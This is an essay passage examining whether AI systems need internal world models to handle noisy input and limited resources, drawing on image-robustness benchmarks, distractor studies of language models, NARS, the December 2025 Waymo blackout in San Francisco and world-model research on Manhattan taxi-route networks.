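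The filter's predictions do make the fault detectable. The readings now fall 5 metres short of the predictions on average, while with a correct model the average difference would be zero. Individual differences vary by about √(4 + 16) ≈ 4.5 metres even without a fault, so a single one is weak evidence, but after 20 readings the pattern would be hard to miss. The robot could then stop and call a porter, which is graceful degradation. A moving average makes no predictions that could be checked in this way. A basic Kalman filter does, but an engineer has to add the check.

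By the working definition, a filter with a correct model understands the robot's motion a little. The comparison supports the claim that a better model helps, but not that one is necessary. A robot that can stop and take more readings can locate itself by averaging them. The internal model principle requires a model of a disturbance only for perfect cancellation, and a robot can usually find a ward without knowing its own position perfectly.

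### Training on corrupted images

Nobody can write an equation for how a dog looks in fog, as they can for how a robot moves down a corridor. Yet researchers have made image-recognition networks far more resistant to fog and similar corruption without giving them an explicit model of anything. This is the most serious evidence so far against the hypothesis that an AI system needs to understand its environment to cope with noise.

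*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the test that most of this work uses. It corrupts ordinary photographs in 15 ways, such as random noise, motion blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The network's score is the average of the 15 results, as a percentage, and lower scores are better.

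The more recent ResNet-50 improved the score to 76.7, mostly by being better at recognising images in general. On Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure of how much corruption raises the error rate, it scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Adding training pictures repainted in artistic styles lowered ResNet-50's main score to 69.3, and a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached 62.2. By 2026 some networks trained on enormous collections of images had scored about 20, which means they made roughly a fifth as many errors as AlexNet.

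A defender of the hypothesis could argue that these networks learned to handle particular corruptions and would fail on others. This is a better reply than saying that the networks must have formed models of their own. Perhaps they have, but inferring this from their scores would make the hypothesis circular.

### Do the gains carry over?

Early results supported this reply. Geirhos (2018) reports in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that networks trained on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion but did extremely badly on others. Even training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't prepare a network for uniform noise.

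Extra training on one kind of distortion can still do little for another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) further trained a common type of image network on 10,000 blurred photographs. Its accuracy on new blurred photographs rose from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent, but its accuracy on noisy ones hardly changed. Training on noise likewise did little for blur. After the extra training, the network reached the right answer at an earlier stage of processing, but its internal features for a clean photograph and a blurred copy were about as similar as before. This is a small study of one network, but it suggests that the training improved how the network used its features more than it improved the features themselves.

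Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation for when gains carry over. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple edits and measured how closely the edited pictures resembled each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error was clearly lower when the resemblance was closer. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks a lot like motion blur, and networks trained on such pictures coped better with motion blur although they had never seen it. Networks benefited even when only a small proportion of the training pictures resembled the corruption.

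Mintun and colleagues then chose new corruptions that looked unlike those in the standard test. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these than on the standard ones, although some still beat ordinary training. So the apparent progress came partly from training on data that resembled the test, though some of it was more general.

Recent scores on ImageNet-C are hard to interpret because networks trained on huge collections of web images have already been exposed to its corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. They therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from tiles that are themselves small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

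The best of 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people overall on these images. The models were far better at recognising objects covered with stickers or geometric shapes, while people did better on the most extreme version of the vertical lines. The people saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, and picking the best model for each distortion makes the models look better. Even so, the result counts against the view that learned responses collapse as soon as conditions become unfamiliar, because networks that had only learned to handle familiar corruptions should have done much worse than people.

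Familiarity with the distortions still helped a great deal. One large network that had learned from the web collection recognised 45.2 per cent of the tiled pictures and 24.6 per cent of those with stickers. After Li and colleagues trained it on the exact distortions, it recognised 80.6 and 67.4 per cent. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from companies including OpenAI and Meta, and found that they were generally not robust even to common edits such as compression and changes in brightness.

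The models and people in the *LAION-C* experiment often made mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues think that the models combine many cues, probably including the background, so a distortion that removes one cue leaves others. They didn't trace which cues the models used, but if they are right, the argument for the hypothesis has a gap. One of its premises is that learned correlations fail in situations outside the list, but a large and varied set of correlations might not all fail at once, so a system that relies on them might be robust without any model of the objects.

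Labelling a photograph is a narrow task, however, because the right label stays the same whatever the distortion and the network doesn't have to act. The delivery robot can move to test whether an obstacle is real. If it turns on the spot, a real trolley stays where it is in the corridor, while a phantom obstacle caused by dust on the scanner turns with the robot. A robot that models its own scanner could use the same test to detect scratches or condensation, even if it had never encountered either. An engineer could write this test as a fixed rule, but a network trained only on recordings of dusty scans might learn to recognise only dust.

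### Irrelevant facts in arithmetic problems

Language models receive irrelevant material when a search returns the wrong document or a user adds a detail that doesn't matter. Researchers first measured how such material affects accuracy with school arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to simple problems and found that accuracy fell sharply.

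Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used additions that sounded more relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such additions lowered the tested models' performance by up to 65 per cent.

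Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *BanglaMATH* (2025) describes a test that adds one irrelevant number to school maths problems in Bangla. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the two best models on the original problems, both changed their reasoning to fit the new number and often went wrong. Its sample answers show that this happens but not how often.

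*DAGGER* (2026), also on problems in Bangla, reports results for smaller models. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, distractors lowered scores by up to 40.7 percentage points, the largest drop being from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent in a model with 3 billion parameters. Models trained to reason at length lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, but they wrote about five times as much text, which may take too long for a robot with nine calls waiting.

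### Reasoning models among distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested larger reasoning models on 11 sets of tasks. They gave the models each task alone, then with an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the task without helping to solve it. One set was the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

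| Model | Problem alone | Unrelated document | Unrelated conversation | Text resembling the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

The two strongest models scored three to eight points lower, which means they solved one or two fewer problems out of 30. DeepSeek-R1 solved about ten fewer when the distractor resembled the real problem. So good mathematical reasoners can now ignore most irrelevant text, though not all do so reliably.

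Scores fell much more on other tasks. On questions that require combining several documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 per cent when the extra text resembled the question. On simulated customer service for a shop, it fell from 74.8 to 25.2 per cent. These tasks are harder because the model has to decide which text to trust as well as which to use. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can check an idea against the problem.

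Lee and colleagues report that distractors reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. That figure is for the smallest model in the table and is based on the harmonic mean, a type of average that a single very low score can pull down, such as this model's 0.8 per cent on the shop task. With an ordinary average over the 11 sets of tasks, the smallest model's loss would be about 45 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's worst loss would be about 29 per cent instead of the published 38.3. These losses are still large, but all the models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

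Tools such as a search program and a calculator helped the models when the input was clean. When the input contained distractors, the models did worse with the tools than without them. Lee and colleagues think the models accepted whatever the tools returned, and that a mistake in one step carried over into later ones. Laban and Hayashi found a similar problem when models relied on their own premature answers.

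They also found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer among distractors. This seems to conflict with the *DAGGER* results, where reasoning models lost less accuracy than others. But a problem that confuses a model may also make it write more, so the confusion could be causing the long reasoning rather than resulting from it. Both results could also hold if training a model to reason helps in general, but extra reasoning about a misleading document lowers accuracy.

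### Habit or missing understanding?

A model that subtracts the small kiwis might not understand what counting fruit involves, or it might have learned that every number in such a problem matters, which is nearly always true in textbooks.

Children learn the same shortcut. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review by specialists in mathematics education, distinguishes standard problems, which need only arithmetic on the given numbers, from problems where the real situation matters. For instance, a porter who has ten boxes and can carry three at a time needs four trips, not 3⅓. Superficial methods often succeed on standard problems and fail on the others. A pupil who answers 3⅓ probably knows that nobody makes a third of a trip but hasn't thought to use that knowledge.

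Using everything in a message can be sensible, because people usually mention things for a reason. Somebody who says that five kiwis are small may mean that they don't count. A robot that ignored all the nurse's seemingly irrelevant remarks would sometimes miss the most important part of her request.

If the failure is only a habit, an instruction should be able to correct it. Shi and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant information did help, which suggests that those models had some ability to recognise it. But when Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with distractors that resembled the task, better prompts only raised its average score from 24.6 to 25.0. Training it on examples with distractors lowered the score to 16.7, so more practice with noisy input did not guarantee improvement. Rewarding it for correct answers raised the score to 31.5,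 and also rewarding it for picking out the useful information raised it slightly further, to 33.4.

A habit of using every number also can't explain why an unrelated document makes a model worse at competition mathematics, since the document contains nothing to add or subtract. Some of that loss may come from the length of the input alone. In the *DAGGER* tests, the most harmful distractors were quantities belonging to a person or thing related to the problem's subject, with error rates of 46 to 94 per cent. These errors look more like a failure to keep track of who has what, which would be a gap in the model's record of the situation.

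So each explanation is probably right for some models and distractors. Bieger and colleagues list ignoring distractions and understanding causal chains as separate abilities, and a system could well have one without the other.

Researchers could separate the explanations better by asking different questions about the same story. If the question is how many kiwis Oliver has, the model should count the five small ones and answer 190. If the question is how many he can sell to a shop that refuses small fruit, the model should subtract them and answer 185. A model that habitually uses every number will get only the second question right, and one that has learned to ignore asides will get only the first. Getting both right across many such pairs, with unfamiliar stories, would be good evidence that a model can work out which facts matter.

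## Too much input and too few resources

A robot that can tell which facts matter still needs time to examine them. It could answer nine waiting calls in 9! = 362,880 orders, and if its software compares 10,000 orders a second, finding the best one takes about 36 seconds. A processor a hundred times faster would cut that to about 0.4 seconds. Ignoring the two least urgent calls would save almost as much time, because seven calls have only 5,040 orders, which take half a second to compare.

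Input overload and resource shortage are largely the same problem, because in both cases demand exceeds capacity and the system has to leave something out, such as a call, a sensor reading or some of the planning. If the hypothesis is right, a system in an unforeseen situation needs to understand enough of its environment to know what it can safely ignore.

### Intelligence as adaptation with too little

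Pei Wang, whose definition of intelligence was the starting point for AERA, considers this predicament part of intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His *A General Theory of Intelligence* justifies the restriction on the grounds that any real machine holds limited data, processes it at a limited speed, and doesn't control what happens around it or when an urgent new goal will arrive.

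Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, explain the three conditions this places on a system. It must be *finite*, with too little memory to store everything and too little time to process it. It must be *open*, meaning that nobody specifies the content of its tasks before building it. And it must work in *real time*, so several tasks may arrive together and one may interrupt another. A program that searches an infinite memory for a stored answer doesn't count as intelligent, so Block's impossibly large table wouldn't either.

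An ordinary queue also fails to meet Wang's definition of intelligence, because it handles calls the same way whatever has happened before. Adaptation, as Xu and Ren quote the definition, involves using past experience to predict the future and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. That is close to having and using a model. But the hypothesis is about which systems cope, and a queue may cope without being intelligent in Wang's sense.

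A robot might also adapt sensibly and still deliver nearly everything late. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition.

### Priorities and revisable beliefs

Wang's reasoning program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), puts the definition into practice. Xu (2026) explains in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that because information reaches the program over time and its computing resources are limited, everything it has learned about the world remains open to revision.

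NARS uses priorities to select what to process next. According to *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), which applies NARS to predicting danger on the road, an item's priority depends on its quality, its past usefulness and its relevance to the current context. The program keeps its concepts in a "bag" and is more likely to pick those with higher priorities. If the chances were proportional to priority, a concept with priority 0.9 would be picked nine times as often as one with priority 0.1. The lower-priority concept would still be picked occasionally, whereas a queue strictly ordered by priority might never reach it under constant overload.

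Each belief has two numbers attached. Suppose the robot has taken a lift n times and the lift worked m times. The *frequency* and *confidence* of the belief that the lift works are

f = m/n and c = n/(n + k),

where k is a constant. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013), an early paper of Wang's, uses k = 2, while Xu gives 1 as the usual value. With k = 1, four successful trips give f = 1 and c = 4/5 = 0.8. If the fifth trip fails, f falls to 0.8 and c rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. After 99 successes, the same failure would lower f only to 0.99. A lift that the robot has never tried has c = 0, so the program doesn't confuse it with a lift that has always failed.

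Beliefs like these take little memory and are quick to update, and they count as an internal model if the program uses them to predict and act. But they record which events tend to follow others, not which events cause others. Xu describes a system whose goal is to avoid being hurt. Pressing a button is followed by no harm 90 per cent of the time, but when a light is on, harm follows 70 per cent of the time. If the goal is written in one common way, the system can conclude that pressing the button is a means of staying unhurt, and it may press it even when the light is on. Xu attributes the mistake to notation that treats avoiding harm as pursuing its absence, and proposes a separate way to write events that the system should avoid.

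There is less evidence about how well NARS copes with a heavy load. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses a version built for real-time work, but its benchmark keeps only problems for which that version gives the expected answer. The benchmark can test whether another program translates English correctly into NARS's formal language, but not whether NARS ranks its tasks well when too many arrive.

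### When to stop planning

Anytime algorithms are programs that can be stopped at any moment and still give a usable answer. A route planner can work this way if it starts with any route that reaches Ward 6, keeps searching for shorter ones and stores the best found so far. A robot that has to leave before the search finishes can then use the stored route, whereas a planner that produces nothing until it finishes would leave the robot without one.

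An anytime algorithm still needs a rule for when to stop. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented in 1987, Horvitz (2013) recommends weighing the benefits of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. The program should continue only while the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks.

Suppose the robot's first route takes 12 minutes. One minute of planning shortens the route by 3 minutes, and a second minute shortens it by another half a minute. If the robot stands still while it plans, it arrives after 12 minutes with no planning, 1 + 9 = 10 minutes with one minute of planning, and 2 + 8.5 = 10.5 minutes with two, so it should stop planning after one minute. If it is waiting for a lift anyway, it should plan for the second minute too, because this shortens the route without delaying its departure.

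Looking only one minute ahead works when each extra minute of planning saves less time than the one before. If a third minute of planning would reveal a shortcut that saves another 4 minutes, the robot would arrive after 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 minutes, and stopping after the first minute would be a mistake. More computation can also make an answer worse. This may have happened when Lee and colleagues' language models reasoned for longer with distractors present.

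The robot can't predict exactly what another minute of planning would produce without doing the planning. It could use an average from earlier deliveries instead, which requires storing only one number. An engineer could even measure the average and program the robot to plan for one minute every time.

An average can hide large differences, though. Suppose the second minute saves 5 minutes on the one delivery in ten when a corridor is closed, and nothing on the others. The average saving is still half a minute, so a robot following the fixed rule never uses the second minute. A robot that knew about the closure would use it and gain 5 − 1 = 4 minutes on those deliveries, or an average of 0.4 minutes (24 seconds) per delivery. If finding out about closures takes longer than that before each delivery, the robot does better with the fixed rule. Knowledge of the environment therefore helps a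 robot decide when to stop thinking, but it is only worth getting if that takes less time than it saves.

### Simple rules that ignore information

Hospitals, shops and computer networks handle overload with queues and fixed priorities. A hospital robot that answers calls from the operating theatre first, then calls from the wards in the order they arrive, can choose its next call almost instantly. It may keep a ward waiting far too long, but a second rule can limit the wait, for instance by moving any call to the front after 20 minutes. Neither rule requires the robot to represent what an operating theatre is.

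Simple rules can also be more accurate than methods that use more information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues studied a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities has more people, it checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city is the national capital. It stops at the first clue that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest.

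In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that gives every clue a weight and adds them up. They used 20 sets of real data on subjects such as city populations and house prices. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new data, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

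This is probably because regression has to estimate many weights from few examples, so some of the weights reflect accidents of the sample. Take-the-best has less to estimate. Its advantage should shrink as the data grow, so ignoring information may not always be wise. Still, the result shows that a system under pressure doesn't necessarily lose accuracy by using less information.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a simple rule works only where it fits the environment. Suppose the robot compares two calls using three clues: whether the call comes from the theatre (worth 4 points), whether it has waited over ten minutes (2 points) and whether it is nearby (1 point). If only one call is from the theatre, the robot can choose it without checking the other clues, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. In a hospital where the clues are worth 3, 2 and 2, a nearby ward call that has waited over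 ten minutes should beat a new theatre call from far away by 4 points to 3, but the same rule would wrongly choose the theatre call.

So somebody has to know which kind of hospital the robot is in. If the engineer knows, the robot can cope without understanding, but only until the hospital changes. The robot could also try several rules and keep whichever leads to the fewest late deliveries. It would need only a record of each rule's results, but it would learn that a rule had stopped working only after some deliveries had gone wrong. The reply therefore supports the narrower claim that fast and safe adaptation needs a model, but doesn't establish that coping with overload does.

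A model also uses scarce resources. With 20 yes-or-no facts about the hospital there are 2²⁰ possible states, so a transition model with a separate probability for every pair of states and each of five actions would have 5 × 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 5.5 trillion. Most facts don't affect each other, so a practical model would omit the connections between them, but the system or its engineer has to discover which connections to omit. Running a model also takes time. If the robot simulates 1,000 possible futures for each of nine calls, at a millisecond per simulation, it needs nine seconds when it may have only one.

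A system can do some of this computation in advance. The robot could run its simulations at night while it charges, work out which rule suits each ward, and use only the rules during the day. An observer during a rush would see a machine following simple rules, even though a model had produced them. This works well for familiar rushes, but when something new happens, the robot has to either find time to use the model or apply a rule that may no longer fit.

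### Long inputs and small budgets

Language models can now accept very long inputs, but they may still use them badly. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NoLiMa* by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text. In one example, the sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because it can't find the answer by matching words.

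The 13 models did well on texts of fewer than 1,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. All 13 supposedly accepted at least 128,000 tokens.

Difficulty in telling which sentence matters may not fully explain these errors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance on mathematics, programming and other questions fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent as the input grew, although the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell even when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space. GPT-4o recovered some of the lost performance when it first wrote out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from those.

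Part of the loss therefore seems to come from how the models process long inputs, and a better understanding of the subject might not remove it. Deleting old text or solving the problem in a fresh, short prompt might help more. But someone or something still has to choose what to keep, and in the Dresden example that choice depends on knowledge of the world.

Simpler methods can also do better when output is limited. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma, He and colleagues made a model trained to reason at length skip that stage and write its solution directly. With a limit of 700 tokens, the direct method scored 51.3 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the usual method scored 28.9 per cent. A model that uses its tokens to explore ideas may have to guess when it reaches the limit, like the planner that produces nothing until it has finished.

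Agents that search the web face a limit on tool calls. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that giving agents more calls soon stopped improving their results, because the agents didn't take their budgets into account. They used their calls better when continually told how many remained. This added only one number to what the agents knew, and ordinary software can supply it. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the losses may be larger or smaller for the leading models of late 2026.

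### The Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis operated by Waymo stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a human a request to confirm that they should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of these requests, and the company's remote staff fell behind.

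Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators a fuller account. Some signals were out by noon, and the company says its cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above normal. Cars wait until somebody answers, so some stayed at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulators' definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that this total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

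City records suggest that the trouble started earlier and was more serious than the company's account implies. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

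Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative spoke at a January hearing of a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo later mentioned in a filing two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, while the city counted at least four incidents. The city says its records are incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency.

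The overload mainly affected the system's human staff. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to tell the city how many cars each assistant supports. There were delays on Waymo's emergency hotline too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

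A failure of this kind can arise even if every car is being careful when it asks for help. Waymo hasn't published its real rates, but suppose 800 cars each have a 1 per cent chance of asking in a given minute, and their requests are independent. The staff will receive about eight requests a minute, and more than 20 only about once in 10,000 minutes, so a team that can answer 20 a minute will almost always keep up. If a power cut gives all the cars the same reason to ask, and raises each one's chance to 10 per cent, about 80 requests will arrive each minute. The staff can't answer them all in time, and hundreds of cars waiting for help can block the streets.

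Better information about the environment would probably have helped. Each car treated a dark signal as a separate problem, although the whole district had lost power. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told ABC7 News that cars with this information don't need to contact the remote staff about dark lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The marking only records the current state, and people supply it. A car also can't use it to predict whether the driver approaching from the left will stop, which is presumably one of the things the confirmation was meant to check.

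A model of the whole fleet might have helped in another way. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. The system would have to work out which car's departure would free the others. This is a causal problem, and it is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

But cruder measures could have prevented much of the damage. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which needs only a threshold on a count. A rule to withdraw cars once enough signals in a district had failed could have taken effect hours before 5:55 pm. Extra staff would have worked too. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that operators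 need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A good model also would not have made up for bad information. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

The case therefore supports the claim that a better model helps, but it is weak evidence that one is necessary. The right rule is also easier to choose in hindsight. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so it no longer suited a larger fleet and a larger outage. The company's engineers recognised this and changed the procedure. Xu and Ren warn that once developers have seen a problem, a system's later success with it may reflect their experience more than its own intelligence.

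Koopman worries that the next emergency could be an earthquake, which could put out the traffic lights and damage the roads at the same time. A car that had learned only to proceed more decisively during a blackout might then do so where it should be more cautious.

The following July, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock used up their batteries and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A car can measure its remaining charge but not how long a jam will last, so it needs either a forecast or a rule to leave while it still has charge to spare. Whoever sets that margin has to make a forecast too.

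## Comparisons of systems with better and worse internal models

The Waymo case can't show how much a better internal model would have helped, because no second fleet with a better model of San Francisco drove through the same power cut. A fairer test would apply the same disturbance to systems that do equally well in ordinary conditions but have internal models of different quality. It would also test the premise that memorised responses and learned correlations fail in situations the designers didn't list.

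### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) came close to running this test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and plotted routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained neural networks on the routes, without the map. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east.

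One network learned from the shortest routes. Another learned from slightly varied shortest routes, as if traffic had changed which way was best. A third learned from random walks through the streets.

All three networks did well on new trips. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes used only real streets, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues also checked individual directions and found that nearly 100 per cent were legal.

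Networks with similar scores for single directions can perform very differently over a long sequence, because small errors add up. A network that is right 99 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of giving 50 correct directions in a row (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 95 per cent. A program can also score highly on single steps without a model of its environment. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all the columns are full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

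They therefore tested whether the networks' answers fitted a single map. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can continue in the same ways, even if they arrived by different routes. The networks scored 0.10 for shortest routes, 0.05 for varied ones and 0.50 for random walks, compared with 1 for the true map.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. They asked the network for routes between 6,400 pairs of points and traced each route from one real intersection to the next. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they drew a second map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. That map looked much more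 like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

Finally, they forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal direction that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
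| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 steps. If 1 per cent of steps are detours, roughly 68 per cent of routes of that length will contain none, almost exactly the share that the first network completed. A single detour was therefore usually enough to stop the network from completing a route. A driver with a map would plan a new route from wherever the detour had led.

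As the hypothesis predicts, the three networks did about equally well in ordinary conditions, but the one whose answers best fitted a single map was by far the most robust. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

But besides having a different map, the random-walk taxi network had about 17 times as many adjustable weights as the shortest-route one and about 39 times as much training text. Size alone can't explain the result, because the network trained on varied shortest routes was just as large as the random-walk one but still collapsed.

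A more serious alternative explanation is that the third network was trained on routes that resembled detours. Its training routes were random walks, which are full of turns that a sensible driver wouldn't take. The shortest-route network's training data included no examples of a taxi leaving the best route and recovering. Mintun and colleagues found that image networks cope best with corruptions that resemble their training pictures, and the taxi networks may have differed for the same reason.

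### The map inside the network

Vafa concluded from the false streets that the network "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan" (quoted in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, 2025). A later study of the same random-walk network suggests that it did have one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a distinct pattern in the model's internal activity for almost every intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could detect it from the activity at least 90 per cent of the time. They could also usually work out which intersection each legal move would lead to.

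To test whether the network used these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the one for another intersection next to the destination. The network's next move was right for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, and never without the edit. The corridor test would provide the same kind of evidence for the hospital robot.

So the network had a good map and used it, but sometimes lost track of where the taxi was. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers at each stage of processing, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew couldn't show whether the network had this fault or a bad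 internal map. Their check with random mistakes couldn't either, because a move chosen for the wrong intersection isn't random.

Many such errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. Grouping states by their legal moves makes this network more robust, although in the Othello networks, confusing boards with the same legal moves looked like a sign of a poor model.

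The harmful slips happened mostly in situations that were rare in training. The signal became especially weak when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1 per cent of those on ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent in a test with longer trips, where they accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that ended in an illegal move. Forced detours create the same situation because they keep leading the taxi away from its destination. The network therefore failed outside familiar conditions even though it had an accurate map and demonstrably used it.

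Beckmann and colleagues compared five networks. The detours in their test were harsher than random detours because, on three-quarters of steps, the test forced the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

| Training | Intersections reliably identified | Next intersection correctly predicted | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
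| Varied shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, larger network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller network, extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The first two networks differ enormously from the others, but the two groups were also trained on different routes. Among the three networks trained on random walks, the quality of the map explains very little. The smaller network predicted the next intersection less accurately than the larger one but completed more rides, apparently because it lost its place about a third as often.

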